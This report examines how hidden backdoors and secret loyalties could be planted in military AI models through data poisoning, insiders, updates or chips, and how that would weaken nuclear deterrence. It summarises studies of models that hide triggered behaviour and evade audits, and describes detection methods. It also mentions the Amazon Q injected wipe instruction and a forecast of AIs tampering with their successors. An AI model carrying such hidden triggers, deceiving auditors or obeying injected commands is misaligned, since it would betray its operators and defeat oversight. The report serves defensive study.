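# Hidden backdoors in military AI and trust in deterrent forces

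## What is a planted trigger, and why would it weaken a deterrent?

A planted trigger, which computer scientists usually call a backdoor, is behaviour that an attacker hides in a system and that appears only under a condition the attacker chooses. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, give the example of an autonomous drone that works normally until it identifies a particular visual marker on the battlefield, then malfunctions or fails to engage its target. Software in a command centre could fail in the same way. Suppose a model sorts satellite and radar data and ranks the tracks for a duty officer. It passes every test because none of the tests contains the trigger pattern. If a rival then fires missiles whose signature includes that pattern, the model classifies them as space debris.

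Nobody has publicly documented a planted trigger in any state's nuclear forces. The evidence on the risk comes mostly from wargames, experiments on civilian models, and precedents in other technologies, and it applies to military systems only by analogy.

### Deterrence, second strike and NC3

A deterrent force discourages attack by threatening retaliation. Against a nuclear-armed enemy, that threat depends on having weapons, and the means of commanding them, that would survive the enemy's first attack. Strategists call retaliation by these surviving forces a second strike. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes mutual assured destruction as the condition in which each side recognises that both it and its opponent have an assured second strike. By this definition, mutual assured destruction requires both sides to recognise these capabilities as well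 as possess them.

Leaders control their nuclear weapons through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people and systems that warn of attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. Hays (2026) describes the American process in *On the Precipice*. Satellites and radars detect a launch, and officers then hold a series of increasingly serious conferences. If the president decides to respond, he proves his identity with a code and chooses among prepared options. A command centre then sends a short encrypted message to the crews over several separate paths, including very low frequency radio that reaches submerged submarines. An intercontinental attack may leave 15 to 30 minutes for all of this. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) counts more than 100 separate NC3 systems in the US Air Force alone, and many more conventional networks and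 sensors feed into them.

Under American doctrine, this apparatus must satisfy the "always/never rule", as Hays describes it. The weapons must always be available for use exactly as the president orders, and must never be usable without the president's explicit authorisation.

### Sabotage, subversion and secret loyalty

In computer security, integrity means that a system is free from secret or unauthorised changes. Banerjee and Aarne expect attackers to break the integrity of AI models mainly through data poisoning, which means corrupting a model's behaviour by altering its training data. An inspector can read the instructions in an ordinary program, but a trained model consists of learned numbers, and behaviour learned from poisoned examples leaves no obvious trace in them.

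Banerjee and Aarne divide these attacks into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes a model less capable, less reliable or wasteful of computing power. Subversion makes the model advance the attacker's interests. Routine performance checks tend to expose sabotage because the model does badly in general, but a subverted model can do its job very well for years. The drone in the opening example is subverted, even though it eventually malfunctions, because it malfunctions only where that helps the enemy.

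A planted trigger is one form of subversion. Another is a secret loyalty, a model's undisclosed disposition to serve a particular actor's interests, with or without a fixed trigger. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call that actor the principal and say it could be an adversary state. Earlier work focused mostly on domestic threats. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson and colleagues acknowledged that foreign adversaries might introduce secret loyalties but considered the leaders of AI projects the greatest risk.

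In their summary of their paper, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, Kwon and colleagues describe two ways such loyalties vary. Activation breadth is how widely the loyalty comes into play. The loyalty may need a single password or signal from the environment to activate, or the model may assess every interaction for a chance to help its principal. Action space breadth is how freely the model chooses what to do, from taking a single action the attacker specified in advance to doing whatever would best serve the principal at the time.

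The drone with its marker is at the narrow end of both scales, while a planning assistant that slanted its advice to suit a rival government's current interests would be at the wide end. A model can also be narrow on one scale and wide on the other. The essay *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* discusses models that stay dormant until they receive a password and then pursue the principal's interests as flexibly as any other secretly loyal model.

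Researchers have built only part of this range. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), to favour a particular politician. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit the politician, the model encouraged the user to act. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met the condition, compared with at most 2.5% of similar conversations that did not and at most 1% of those about a different politician. Auditors who could only converse with the models could not reliably tell them from clean ones. Knowing whom the loyalty served helped, but detection stayed low.

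These were chat models with at most 32 billion parameters, and giving bad advice is very different from disabling a missile. One comparison in the study is still relevant to military use. A model that Lamerton and Roger trained with a fixed trigger reached nearly 100% activation after fewer than 1,000 examples, while the more flexible loyalty took far longer to instil and still failed in three cases out of ten. A rival that wants a force to fail on one particular day has little use for that flexibility and would probably prefer a fixed trigger. The widest kind of loyalty, in which a model schemes for an attacker without any trigger, remains a forecast. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of their time lacked the situational awareness and agency for it, but thought that models might acquire both in the near future.

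### Where AI sits around nuclear forces

Governments say humans keep the launch decision. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, promised Congress in March 2025 that a human would be "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision on using nuclear weapons. The American and Chinese presidents had endorsed human control of that decision four months earlier. Congress declared in the defence act for fiscal year 2025 that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards".

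In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures, but he thought it "all but certain" that AI would enter adjacent systems. Hays reports that the United States has likewise made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision nodes of NC3, though there is a good deal of activity around them. American agencies are exploring AI that merges warning data and distinguishes real missiles from debris or solar reflections, and the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered data.

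Sources disagree about how fast this is moving. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp describe nuclear uses as "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They say the department is focused on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and that AI has already supported analysis and planning for operations in Iran. They mention one nuclear use under way, in the cybersecurity of NC3. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* is more alarmed, drawing on government documents, contracting records and commanders' statements. It describes AI entering the systems that predict an enemy's launch and identify what to disable beforehand, work the military calls "left of launch". The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests, because predicting a launch comes before the decision that officials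 have reserved for humans. Admiral Richard Correll, the current head of Strategic Command, made a similar distinction in 2026. According to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, he said that AI would not replace humans for key decisions but would help analysts spot signs of change early.

Almost all of this concerns the United States, and the public record on other nuclear-armed states is thinner. Even for the United States, the promise of human control addresses only part of the problem. A president could make the decision using a corrupted picture of an attack, and the order would still have to pass through software to reach a crew. Shanahan particularly worries that leaders may not know that AI has shaped what they see.

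### Three harms

The most obvious harm is that a force might not act when its commanders order it to. This breaks the "always" half of the American rule and is the failure an aggressor would most want. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop Again*, suggest that a state might hack a rival's automated nuclear system so that the rival could not retaliate after a first strike. This kind of failure could happen even if the weapons themselves contain no AI. A model that discards genuine warnings could leave crews waiting for an order, as could one that reroutes messages around a damaged network but drops the launch order.

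A compromised force might instead act wrongly. Schwartz and Horowitz note that an outsider could hack automated systems to start a nuclear war between its enemies. If humans control launch, an attacker would more likely corrupt the information they rely on. A warning model could falsely indicate an attack, and a planning model could assign weapons to the wrong targets. The harm could also build slowly, as in Banerjee and Aarne's example of analysts who rely on a system that consistently underestimates an adversary's capabilities.

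A backdoored model could also leak a force's plans. Submarines and mobile missile launchers survive mainly because an enemy cannot find them, so a model that handles their patrol schedules or maintenance could do great damage by passing on that information. Banerjee and Aarne describe an indirect version in a fictional scenario set in 2028. Chinese intelligence corrupts a popular coding model so that it writes exploitable flaws whenever it recognises an American software environment, and the flaws later give Chinese agencies access to military and other systems. A leak breaks neither half of the always/never rule when it happens. The owner sees no malfunction and learns of the damage, if ever, when the enemy's first strike hits forces that were supposed to be hidden.

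### Planted faults and accidental ones

Nuclear command systems have always had faults, and their designers know a lot about catching them. In 1979, an error involving a training tape at NORAD, the North American air defence command, led to a threat assessment conference, though Hays notes that it did not escalate to the next stage, a missile attack conference. One standard safeguard is to require more than one independent kind of sensor to indicate an attack before anyone believes it is real. This works well against accidents because unrelated sensors seldom fail in the same way at the same time.

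An attacker can make many systems fail at once. If ten systems each have a one-in-ten chance of failing by accident, and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. But if all ten run the same model and a rival has planted a trigger in it, the chance that they fail together is roughly the chance that the trigger works, and adding an eleventh copy does not help. The rival can also choose when they fail, by saving the signal for the day of the attack.

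Risk rankings can look different for the same reason. Hays places predictive maintenance and routine monitoring of force status among the low-risk uses of AI because they have limited direct strategic consequences. That seems right for ordinary errors, but less obviously so for errors that someone has chosen. A monitoring model that reports a disabled force as ready could be quite valuable to a rival.

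It is hard to tell from a model's behaviour whether anyone intended it. In July 2025 Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, turned out to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of its own origins. Kwon and colleagues use the case to illustrate what a secret loyalty could look like in a deployed system, whether or not anyone intended it. A military that found something similar in a warning model would also struggle to tell whether it was deliberate, possibly in the middle of a crisis.

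### Fact and belief

A system is either compromised or clean, and its owner either suspects it or trusts it. Each combination has its own consequences.

| | Owner trusts the system | Owner suspects the system |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean** | The deterrent works as its designers intended. | The weapons work, but the owner doubts that it could retaliate. |
| **Compromised** | The owner relies on a force that a rival may be able to disable. | The owner can switch to other means, if it has them. |

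The owner cannot tell which row its system belongs in. If its tests do not reveal triggers, any system, trusted or suspected, looks the same whether or not a rival has tampered with it. A state that suspects its system may therefore pay to replace a clean one, or keep a compromised one because an investigation found nothing.

Doubt about a system can do harm even when nobody has planted a trigger in it. Shanahan argues that a state which loses confidence in its ability to retaliate has more incentive to strike first. He was writing about AI that could locate submarines, so applying his argument to planted triggers is an inference, but a suspected trigger could cause the same loss of confidence. He adds that the mere perception that a state is integrating AI into nuclear command could be destabilising.

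A compromised system that its owner still trusts is dangerous because only the rival knows it is compromised. The owner may stand firm in a crisis because it believes its second strike will work, while the rival that planted the trigger believes it will fail. Mutual deterrence, as Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green describe it, has then lapsed without the owner knowing.

The rival also can't be sure that the trigger will work. Testing it on the live force would risk exposing it, and the owner may have retrained or replaced the model since the attack. A trigger that works almost every time in a laboratory may fail years later in a system the attacker has never handled. A cautious rival should still be deterred if it would find retaliation from even a few surviving warheads intolerable, but one that already believes war is coming may be more willing to gamble on the trigger.

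## How could a rival get a trigger into a military model?

A military model often begins as a civilian one. A company trains a large general-purpose model, called a base model, on text, code and images, mostly from public sources. The company or a contractor then adapts it with a smaller set of chosen examples, a step called fine-tuning. Engineers install the result on military networks and keep updating it while it is in use. Different people handle the model at each stage, and a rival could try to reach it through any of them.

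### Public data and the base model

Anyone who can publish on the web has some access to the first stage. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the public datasets and ready-made models it builds on. Their report concluded a programme on planted triggers at IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. They note that parts of large datasets sit on websites that can change owners, so data that was clean when compiled may not be when a developer downloads it.

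This route is cheap, but the attacker can't know whether the poisoned text will survive filtering, end up in the training set or have the intended effect, which is why Banerjee and Aarne call it "spray and pray".

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a trigger did not grow with model size in the small research models they tested. Those models had at most 13 billion parameters, and the triggers had simple effects such as making a model produce gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that this does not prove that equally few documents could teach a leading model to smuggle out data. Banerjee and Aarne therefore go beyond the evidence when they suggest that a small number of samples can poison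 models of any size. In newer experiments in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), sensitivity to poisoning depended on both a model's size and how far its training had progressed. Anthropic, an AI company whose researchers took part in the 2025 study, thinks attackers struggle less with the number of documents needed than with getting any text they control into a training set.

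Developers can defend this stage by filtering the data and recording where it came from, but the filters would have to be extremely accurate. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that an attacker would need to supply a thousand times as much poisoned text to overcome a filter that caught 99.9% of it. Even that amount would be less than a thousandth of 1% of the training data for a model with five trillion parameters. The calculation assumes that the finding from small models holds at that size, which nobody has shown publicly.

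Sources disagree about whether anyone has carried out such an attack outside a laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne say someone has. In their example, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 trained on, which let users bypass the model's safeguards. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild", and they found no coordinated attacks when they ran their detection methods on models from public repositories. The DeepSeek case rests on an account that Pliny co-wrote. If that account is accurate, public text can change a commercial model's behavior, though bypassing a chatbot's safeguards is very different from covertly sabotaging a weapon.

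Company staff who handle the training data and the model's parameters, or an intruder who steals their credentials, could swap the finished model for a poisoned copy. To defend against this, the company can compute a digital fingerprint of the approved model, check that the installed one matches it, and require several people to authorise any release. The fingerprint check detects a swap made after approval, but it can't detect poisoning during training, because the parameters are constantly changing and there is no fixed version to compare.

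Companies that rent outside platforms to train or run their models give still more people a way to reach those models. Reese and colleagues describe how researchers at the security firm Wiz found weaknesses in the AI services of SAP and Hugging Face that exposed customers' private models. An attacker with the same access might have altered the models.

### Classified fine-tuning and contractors

Until recently, models on American classified networks could process secret documents but were not trained on them. The Decoder, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that the Pentagon plans secure centres where companies would train versions of their models on classified data. The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would need security clearances to see it.

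A rival would need one of those people, or someone who prepares the training examples. Banerjee and Aarne think poisoning is more likely to succeed here than on the open web, because an insider can study the filters and write examples that pass them. They also suspect that companies vet fine-tuning data less strictly than public data. Their proposed defences include stronger insider-threat programmes, separate teams for different filters, tamper-proof records of every change, and planting harmful examples to check that the filters still work.

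Even a secure centre may train models on some data from outside. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) notes that well-labelled examples are scarce in military cyber defence, so developers may have to use open datasets. Those datasets can carry triggers into an otherwise closed training process.

Contractors also run many of the systems around a model. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks through a 2024 deal with the software company Palantir and Amazon Web Services (AWS), which operated the platforms and cloud services that hosted it. Administrators at such contractors may never see the training data, but they might be able to replace a model or change its standing instructions. The military can limit this risk by dividing administrators' powers and checking the running model against the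 approved version.

### Chips, updates and field use

Several companies handle a chip before it reaches a military data centre, including its designers, its manufacturer and the suppliers of its built-in software. A rival would need to infiltrate one of them or swap parts in transit. Rigging a chip to cause one particular wrong answer in a model that does not yet exist looks much harder than poisoning the model. A corrupted chip could still undermine the fingerprint check by reporting a false match. States guard against chip tampering mainly by buying from factories they have vetted.

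Each update gives an attacker another chance to tamper with a model that has already passed its tests. In July 2025 an attacker got a malicious instruction into the official release of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant. Sandelin (2026), in *Your Defense Code Is Already AI-Generated. Now What?*, writes that the compromised extension had more than 964,000 installations and stayed available for two days. The instruction told the assistant to wipe users' systems and failed only because the attacker had made a syntax error. A signature proving that an update came from the supplier offers little protection once an attacker has entered the supplier's build process. The military can hold back each update and test it in isolation, but it then has to run older software for longer.

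In the field, the enemy controls part of what the sensors see, so it can present a trigger to a model that already has a backdoor. If the military later retrains the model on field data, the enemy may also have shaped some of the new training examples. The defences at this stage limit the damage by restricting the model to narrow tasks and monitoring its behaviour. Saltini (2024), in *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, adds that crews should be able to return to manual control. She warns that poisoned data could make a system mistake friendly forces for hostile ones.

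### What makes the military case harder

Militaries try to keep their most secret networks separate from the public internet. This makes it difficult for an attacker to reach a model after engineers install it, but it does not keep out a trigger that was already in the model. The attacker can't easily repair the trigger or find out whether it survived, and a model that leaks submarine schedules needs some way to get them to the attacker.

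A backdoor that disables a force doesn't need to send data out, but its trigger has to reach the model during a war, through sensors and software that may first reduce a radar return to a few numbers. The attacker would have to predict this processing years ahead. To avoid that problem, the attacker could choose a trigger that the war itself will produce. Sandelin describes a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to write sound code until the calendar year changed and to insert security flaws afterwards, so nobody had to send it a signal. But a condition broad enough to occur reliably in war may also occur in an exercise, where the owner could notice the failure and investigate.

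Retraining may then erase the trigger. When Souly and colleagues continued training a poisoned model on clean data, the trigger weakened at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They did not test whether triggers planted in a base model survive realistic fine-tuning, and they call earlier findings inconclusive. The date-based trigger in Anthropic's experiment survived safety training, but the researchers had not planted it during the base model's training. An outsider who poisons public data needs the trigger to survive every later stage of training. A trigger planted in the last round of fine-tuning goes through less retraining, but planting it there probably takes an insider.

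### What makes it easier

A rival has few targets to choose from. According to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), Claude was the only model available in the American military's classified systems in February 2026, and a senior official conceded that replacing it would be massively disruptive. By May, the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. These agreements cover networks for secret data and the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

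Using more suppliers reduces reliance on one model, but eight suppliers may not provide eight independent base models. AWS and Oracle, for example, are best known for renting out computing power rather than building base models. If several military tools share a base model, a rival that poisons it once may put a backdoor in all of them.

A rival could also corrupt the tools that write the software around the military's models, without touching the models themselves. Sandelin, who works on AI at a NATO agency, argues that AI-written code already runs throughout the defence supply chain. A command system may use an operating system and hundreds of shared libraries whose maintainers rely on coding assistants, and nobody keeps a full record of which parts an AI wrote. He says nearly all these assistants run on three or four base models with overlapping training data. A corrupted coding model,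 as in Banerjee and Aarne's 2028 scenario, could therefore affect programs on networks the attacker has never entered.

Inspectors can at least read code, but they miss many flaws. Sandelin cites an experiment in which 30 professional developers reviewed a web application with seven known vulnerabilities. On average they found a third of the vulnerabilities, and nobody found all seven. Telling reviewers to concentrate on security improved detection eightfold. He also recommends having a different model check the code, recording the code's origin when a tool generates it, and watching how the software behaves in use.

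His account of the danger is weaker where he applies a laboratory attack to models that write code for millions of people. The attack used 160 poisoned files in a training set of 80,000, which is far smaller than a commercial model's training set.

### Crypto AG and the exploding pagers

Intelligence services have sold compromised equipment to their targets before. The two best-known cases did not involve AI, but they give some idea of the effort required.

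The Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments. Its founder, Boris Hagelin, had cooperated with American codebreakers since the 1950s, and in 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought the company. They rigged its machines so that the encryption looked sound to customers but the agencies' codebreakers could read the messages. The Germans left in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed the operation in 2020, drawing on the agencies' internal histories.

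Owning the company gave the two agencies access to every design, and the customers paid for the machines. The operation took decades and depended on a cover story that most of the company's employees believed. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months, but he knew nothing about the arrangement. Several governments suspended their orders afterward. Iran soon resumed buying, according to the CIA history. The Soviet Union and China, the main adversaries, had never been customers because they distrusted the company's Western ties.

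Hezbollah's pagers were closer to a planted trigger, because they worked normally until a signal arrived. On 17 September 2024 thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, exploded across Lebanon, killing at least 12 people, including two children, and wounding more than 2,700. Hezbollah had turned to pagers because it feared that Israel could track mobile phones. Israeli intelligence had hidden explosives in the battery packs and sold the devices through intermediaries under a Taiwanese manufacturer's brand. Reuters reported that Hezbollah had put the pagers through airport scanners and found nothing. Hand-held radios exploded the next day, and the Washington Post reported that Israel had been getting those into Lebanon since 2015.

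Here too the attacker had got inside the supply chain and could build the fault into the product. It could also set the devices off easily, because pagers receive messages from outside. An attacker would have no such easy way to reach a model on a closed network. American officials told reporters that Israel acted when it did because it feared Hezbollah was about to discover the explosives. A rival with a trigger in a deterrent force could face the same pressure to use it before it was discovered.

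A foreign state could hardly buy a leading American AI company in secret, so a rival of the United States would need another way to plant a trigger. A military that builds on an open-weight model from a rival country is more exposed, because the rival's own developers trained the model.

### Insiders, outsiders and cheaper ways to attack

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, since they have the money, the skill and a military reason to try, although a state that is caught risks retaliation. They think terrorist groups might try to poison public data in crude ways, and that criminals would find little profit in such attacks. They also list AI systems that tamper with their successors for their own reasons, but regard this as a future danger.

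A rival state can plant a trigger through outsiders or insiders. Outsiders are hard to identify and can try many times, but they can't see the developer's filters or tests. An insider can see both and act late in the process, but leaves records and risks prison. Most of the insider cases that Reese and colleagues describe involve theft of trade secrets. The case closest to sabotage occurred at the Chinese company ByteDance, where an intern allegedly disrupted a model's training by altering code.

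An outsider can also become an insider over time. XZ Utils is a small compression program present in most Linux systems. An attacker spent more than two years making useful contributions to it, gained the trust of the people who ran it and then inserted a backdoor. Sandelin recounts that a Microsoft engineer found the backdoor in March 2024 after noticing that some connections were taking half a second too long.

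A rival patient enough to plant a trigger in a model might prefer other attacks. An agent inside a defence contractor could copy war plans or install ordinary malicious software, and would know fairly soon whether it had worked. Some attackers already appear to have chosen simpler methods. Reese and colleagues report that malicious models found in a public repository ran harmful code on the user's computer and had no hidden trigger. An enemy can also fool a model that has no backdoor, without access to its training. In one of Saltini's examples, the enemy alters drone imagery to disguise a mobile missile launcher.

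For spying and most sabotage, ordinary malicious software would probably serve a rival better than a planted trigger. But such software needs a foothold on the target network, and defenders have long experience of searching for it. A planted trigger arrives inside a product that the owner has approved and needs no further contact until the day of use. It could therefore be worth planting if a rival wants to disable a closed system that it does not expect to be able to reach once a war has begun.

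## Can a state certify that its military AI carries no planted trigger?

Certification is a formal finding, to a stated standard of confidence, that a force may rely on a system. Nuclear weapons engineers have worked to numerical standards for decades. The American limits on accidental detonation are usually traced to a 1968 letter by Carl Walske, then the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy. The chance of an accidental nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal storage and handling, or one in a million in an accident such as a fire or an aircraft crash.

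Engineers could not crash a million aircraft to prove these figures, so the designers put separate barriers between the warhead and anything that might set it off. One is a switch that closes only when it receives a particular electrical pattern, which a fire or lightning strike is unlikely to produce. Engineers can test each barrier on its own and calculate the chance that all of them fail together.

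A large trained model has no separate barriers to test. An attacker who plants a trigger also chooses a pattern that ordinary events will almost never produce, using the weapon designers' technique against the owner. No nuclear-armed state appears to have published a numerical standard for planted triggers, so the safety figures are only a comparison.

### Why random tests miss triggers

Suppose a model fails each test with some unknown probability *p*, and the tests are independent. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To claim with 95% confidence that *p* is below one in a million, testers need enough passes in a row that a model with a failure rate of one in a million would have only a 5% chance of achieving them. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For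 a failure rate of one in a million, *n* is about three million.

The testers therefore need about 3 million tests without a failure. At ten tests a second, that takes three and a half days. If the model fails once, they need about 4.7 million tests in all to make the same claim. Matching the one-in-a-billion standard would take 3 billion failure-free tests, which is still feasible if they run many copies of the model at once.

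This reasoning assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the situations the model will meet. That is reasonable for accidents, but a rival who planted a trigger can choose the situation. Suppose one possible input in 10^12 sets off the trigger. The chance that a billion random tests include such an input is 1 − (1 − 10^−12)^(10^9), or about 0.1%. Testers would need nearly 700 billion tests for an even chance of finding the trigger.

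If a model passed a billion tests on random inputs without failing, testers could correctly report with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than three in a billion such inputs. But a rival that had planted a trigger would send it on the day of an attack, and the model would probably fail.

Real triggers can be far rarer than one in 10^12. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, note that a modern model's vocabulary often exceeds 32,000 tokens. Even 32,000 tokens allow about 3 × 10^22 sequences of five, so testers need some way to narrow the search.

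### Auditing behaviour

One way to check is to look for signs of hidden behavior in a model. Auditors ask it about its aims, or invent situations in which a rival would benefit from bad advice. They can also present the same case twice, changing only the name of the country involved, and compare the answers. This is a black-box audit, because the auditors see only the model's inputs and outputs.

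In 2025 Anthropic researchers tested how well auditors could find a hidden objective they had trained into a model. The model had learned to exploit flaws in the automated system that scored its answers during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three teams, which could examine the model's internals and training data, found it. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the objective. Lamerton and Roger report in their summary of the experiment that simply asking the model about its objective never worked under realistic conditions.

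This is encouraging for auditors with full access, though four teams make a small sample. The hidden objective was also easier to find than a military trigger would be, because it affected the model's answers in many ordinary conversations. Auditors could notice odd answers and look for the cause, which they couldn't do if the model misbehaved only when it received one particular radar signature.

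Auditors who suspect a particular rival can search more systematically. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing each plausible combination of beneficiary and activating condition and comparing the results with matched controls. A defence ministry probably has no more than five serious rivals to consider, but the number of possible conditions has no obvious limit. With five rivals, 10,000 conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, the auditors would need a million conversations, and they might still miss the right condition. Banerjee and Aarne conclude that black-box methods alone are not enough for national security.

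### Inspecting the model's internals

An owner with access to the model's parameters can also inspect its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes an input. In 2024 Anthropic researchers used activations to study the model that wrote insecure code once the calendar year changed. They gave it two short texts in which an AI was asked whether it was helpful, and answered "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They subtracted one text's activations from the other's to get a direction in the space of possible activations, then measured how far each new prompt moved the model's activations along that direction.

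Given one prompt that would produce insecure code and one harmless prompt, this simple probe ranked the dangerous one higher 99.3% of the time. The researchers built it without using any information about the trigger or the bad behaviour.

Part of this success may come from how they planted the behaviour. When they tried 1,000 random directions instead, the best scored 95.3%, which suggests that the hidden behaviour was unusually conspicuous. The researchers warned that this might be an artefact of their training method. A state hiding a trigger in a rival's model would have good reason to make it less conspicuous.

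The probe also works only on prompts that contain the trigger. It could raise an alarm while the model is in use, but it would find nothing in peacetime tests that never include the trigger, so the owner of a warning system might get the probe's first alarm only as an enemy attack began.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) describes experiments on models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, in which a fixed phrase made the model continue English text in French or German. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations down into separate features that people can try to interpret. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the trigger. They also found that the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour, so an owner who disabled such a feature could leave the behaviour in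 place.

A newer method does not require the owner to know the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) compares the suspect model with a public model that the researchers assume is clean. They train the public model on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect's. Because those prompts don't include the trigger, the public model learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then run both models on a larger set of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the two models' activations differ.

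Both the trigger and prompts on related subjects tend to produce a large difference, so an auditor can work towards a trigger that is not in the test set. One test model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter, and other prompts about the books also ranked high. The ranking scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order, on a scale where 1 means that all the relevant prompts come first.

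The method did less well on a copy of another Anthropic test model, which responded to a fixed code word. It scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. The lower score may be because a code word has few related subjects that could reveal it. A trigger in a radar signature could be equally isolated, and nobody has reported trying the method on sensor data.

The method also depends on the reference model being clean. If the suspect and the reference both came from a public base model that a rival had poisoned, both might carry the trigger, and the method would find no difference between them. Haselhorst and colleagues tested one natural strategy for evading the method, in which an attacker who knew about it trained the suspect to resemble the reference. The attacker could not suppress the signal without weakening the hidden behaviour, but a state could try many other strategies.

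### IARPA's blind tests

Researchers who invent a detector usually also build the models they test it on. IARPA separated the two jobs in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020. Research teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. NIST ran them on isolated machines against models the teams had never seen, so nobody could adjust a detector by hand during a test.

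According to Reese and colleagues, the programme produced 19,264 models, about half of them with planted triggers. The models included image classifiers, text analysers, programs trained to navigate game-like worlds, and detectors of malicious software. The largest were language models with up to 9 billion parameters, but the sets built for large language models contained only 194 models, about 1% of the total. The programme therefore provides much more evidence about small, specialised models than about the general-purpose models the Pentagon is now buying.

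One of the two approaches that emerged is weight analysis, in which a detector examines a model's parameters for statistical anomalies without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when there was a reference set of similar models to learn from. It worked much worse on large models, where a planted trigger changes the parameters too little to stand out. A military with one custom-built model would also lack a reference set of clean and compromised copies.

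In trigger inversion, a detector works backwards from the model's answers to the input that might produce them. For an image classifier, it can take each possible label in turn and look for a small alteration that makes the model apply that label to almost any picture. If one label needs a suspiciously small alteration, the detector may have found a trigger. Reese and colleagues call this arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as the models grew larger, though it needs far more computing power.

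Detectors often raised false alarms by mistaking a model's ordinary errors for triggers, and the teams had to design filters to remove them. Detectors also found real flaws that nobody had planted. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an enemy could exploit that shortcut just as it could exploit a planted trigger. An owner would want to fix either kind of flaw, but finding one is not evidence that a rival planted it.

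Teams also found that a detector built for images needed substantial rework to handle text. Reese and colleagues judged traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models and too computationally demanding, because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, days after the date on IARPA's report, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a way around part of this problem. They found that a compromised language model often memorises the examples an attacker used to plant the trigger. Their scanner gets the model to reproduce some of those examples, so it doesn't have to search every possible sequence of tokens.

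The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, under 510 different settings. It then looks for fragments that recur in the output, with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It places each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and measures three effects. The model tends to process a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and the trigger makes the model's output less varied and different from what it would normally produce. The fragments that show these effects most strongly become candidate triggers.

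The scanner often needs to recover only part of the trigger. In one model with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger produced the hidden behaviour about half the time. Larger models varied in how much of the trigger they needed.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes tests of a scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The trade publication AI News reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (about 88%) with a trigger that led to a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. But 13 is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flags about 20% of clean models would still have a 5% chance of clearing all 13.

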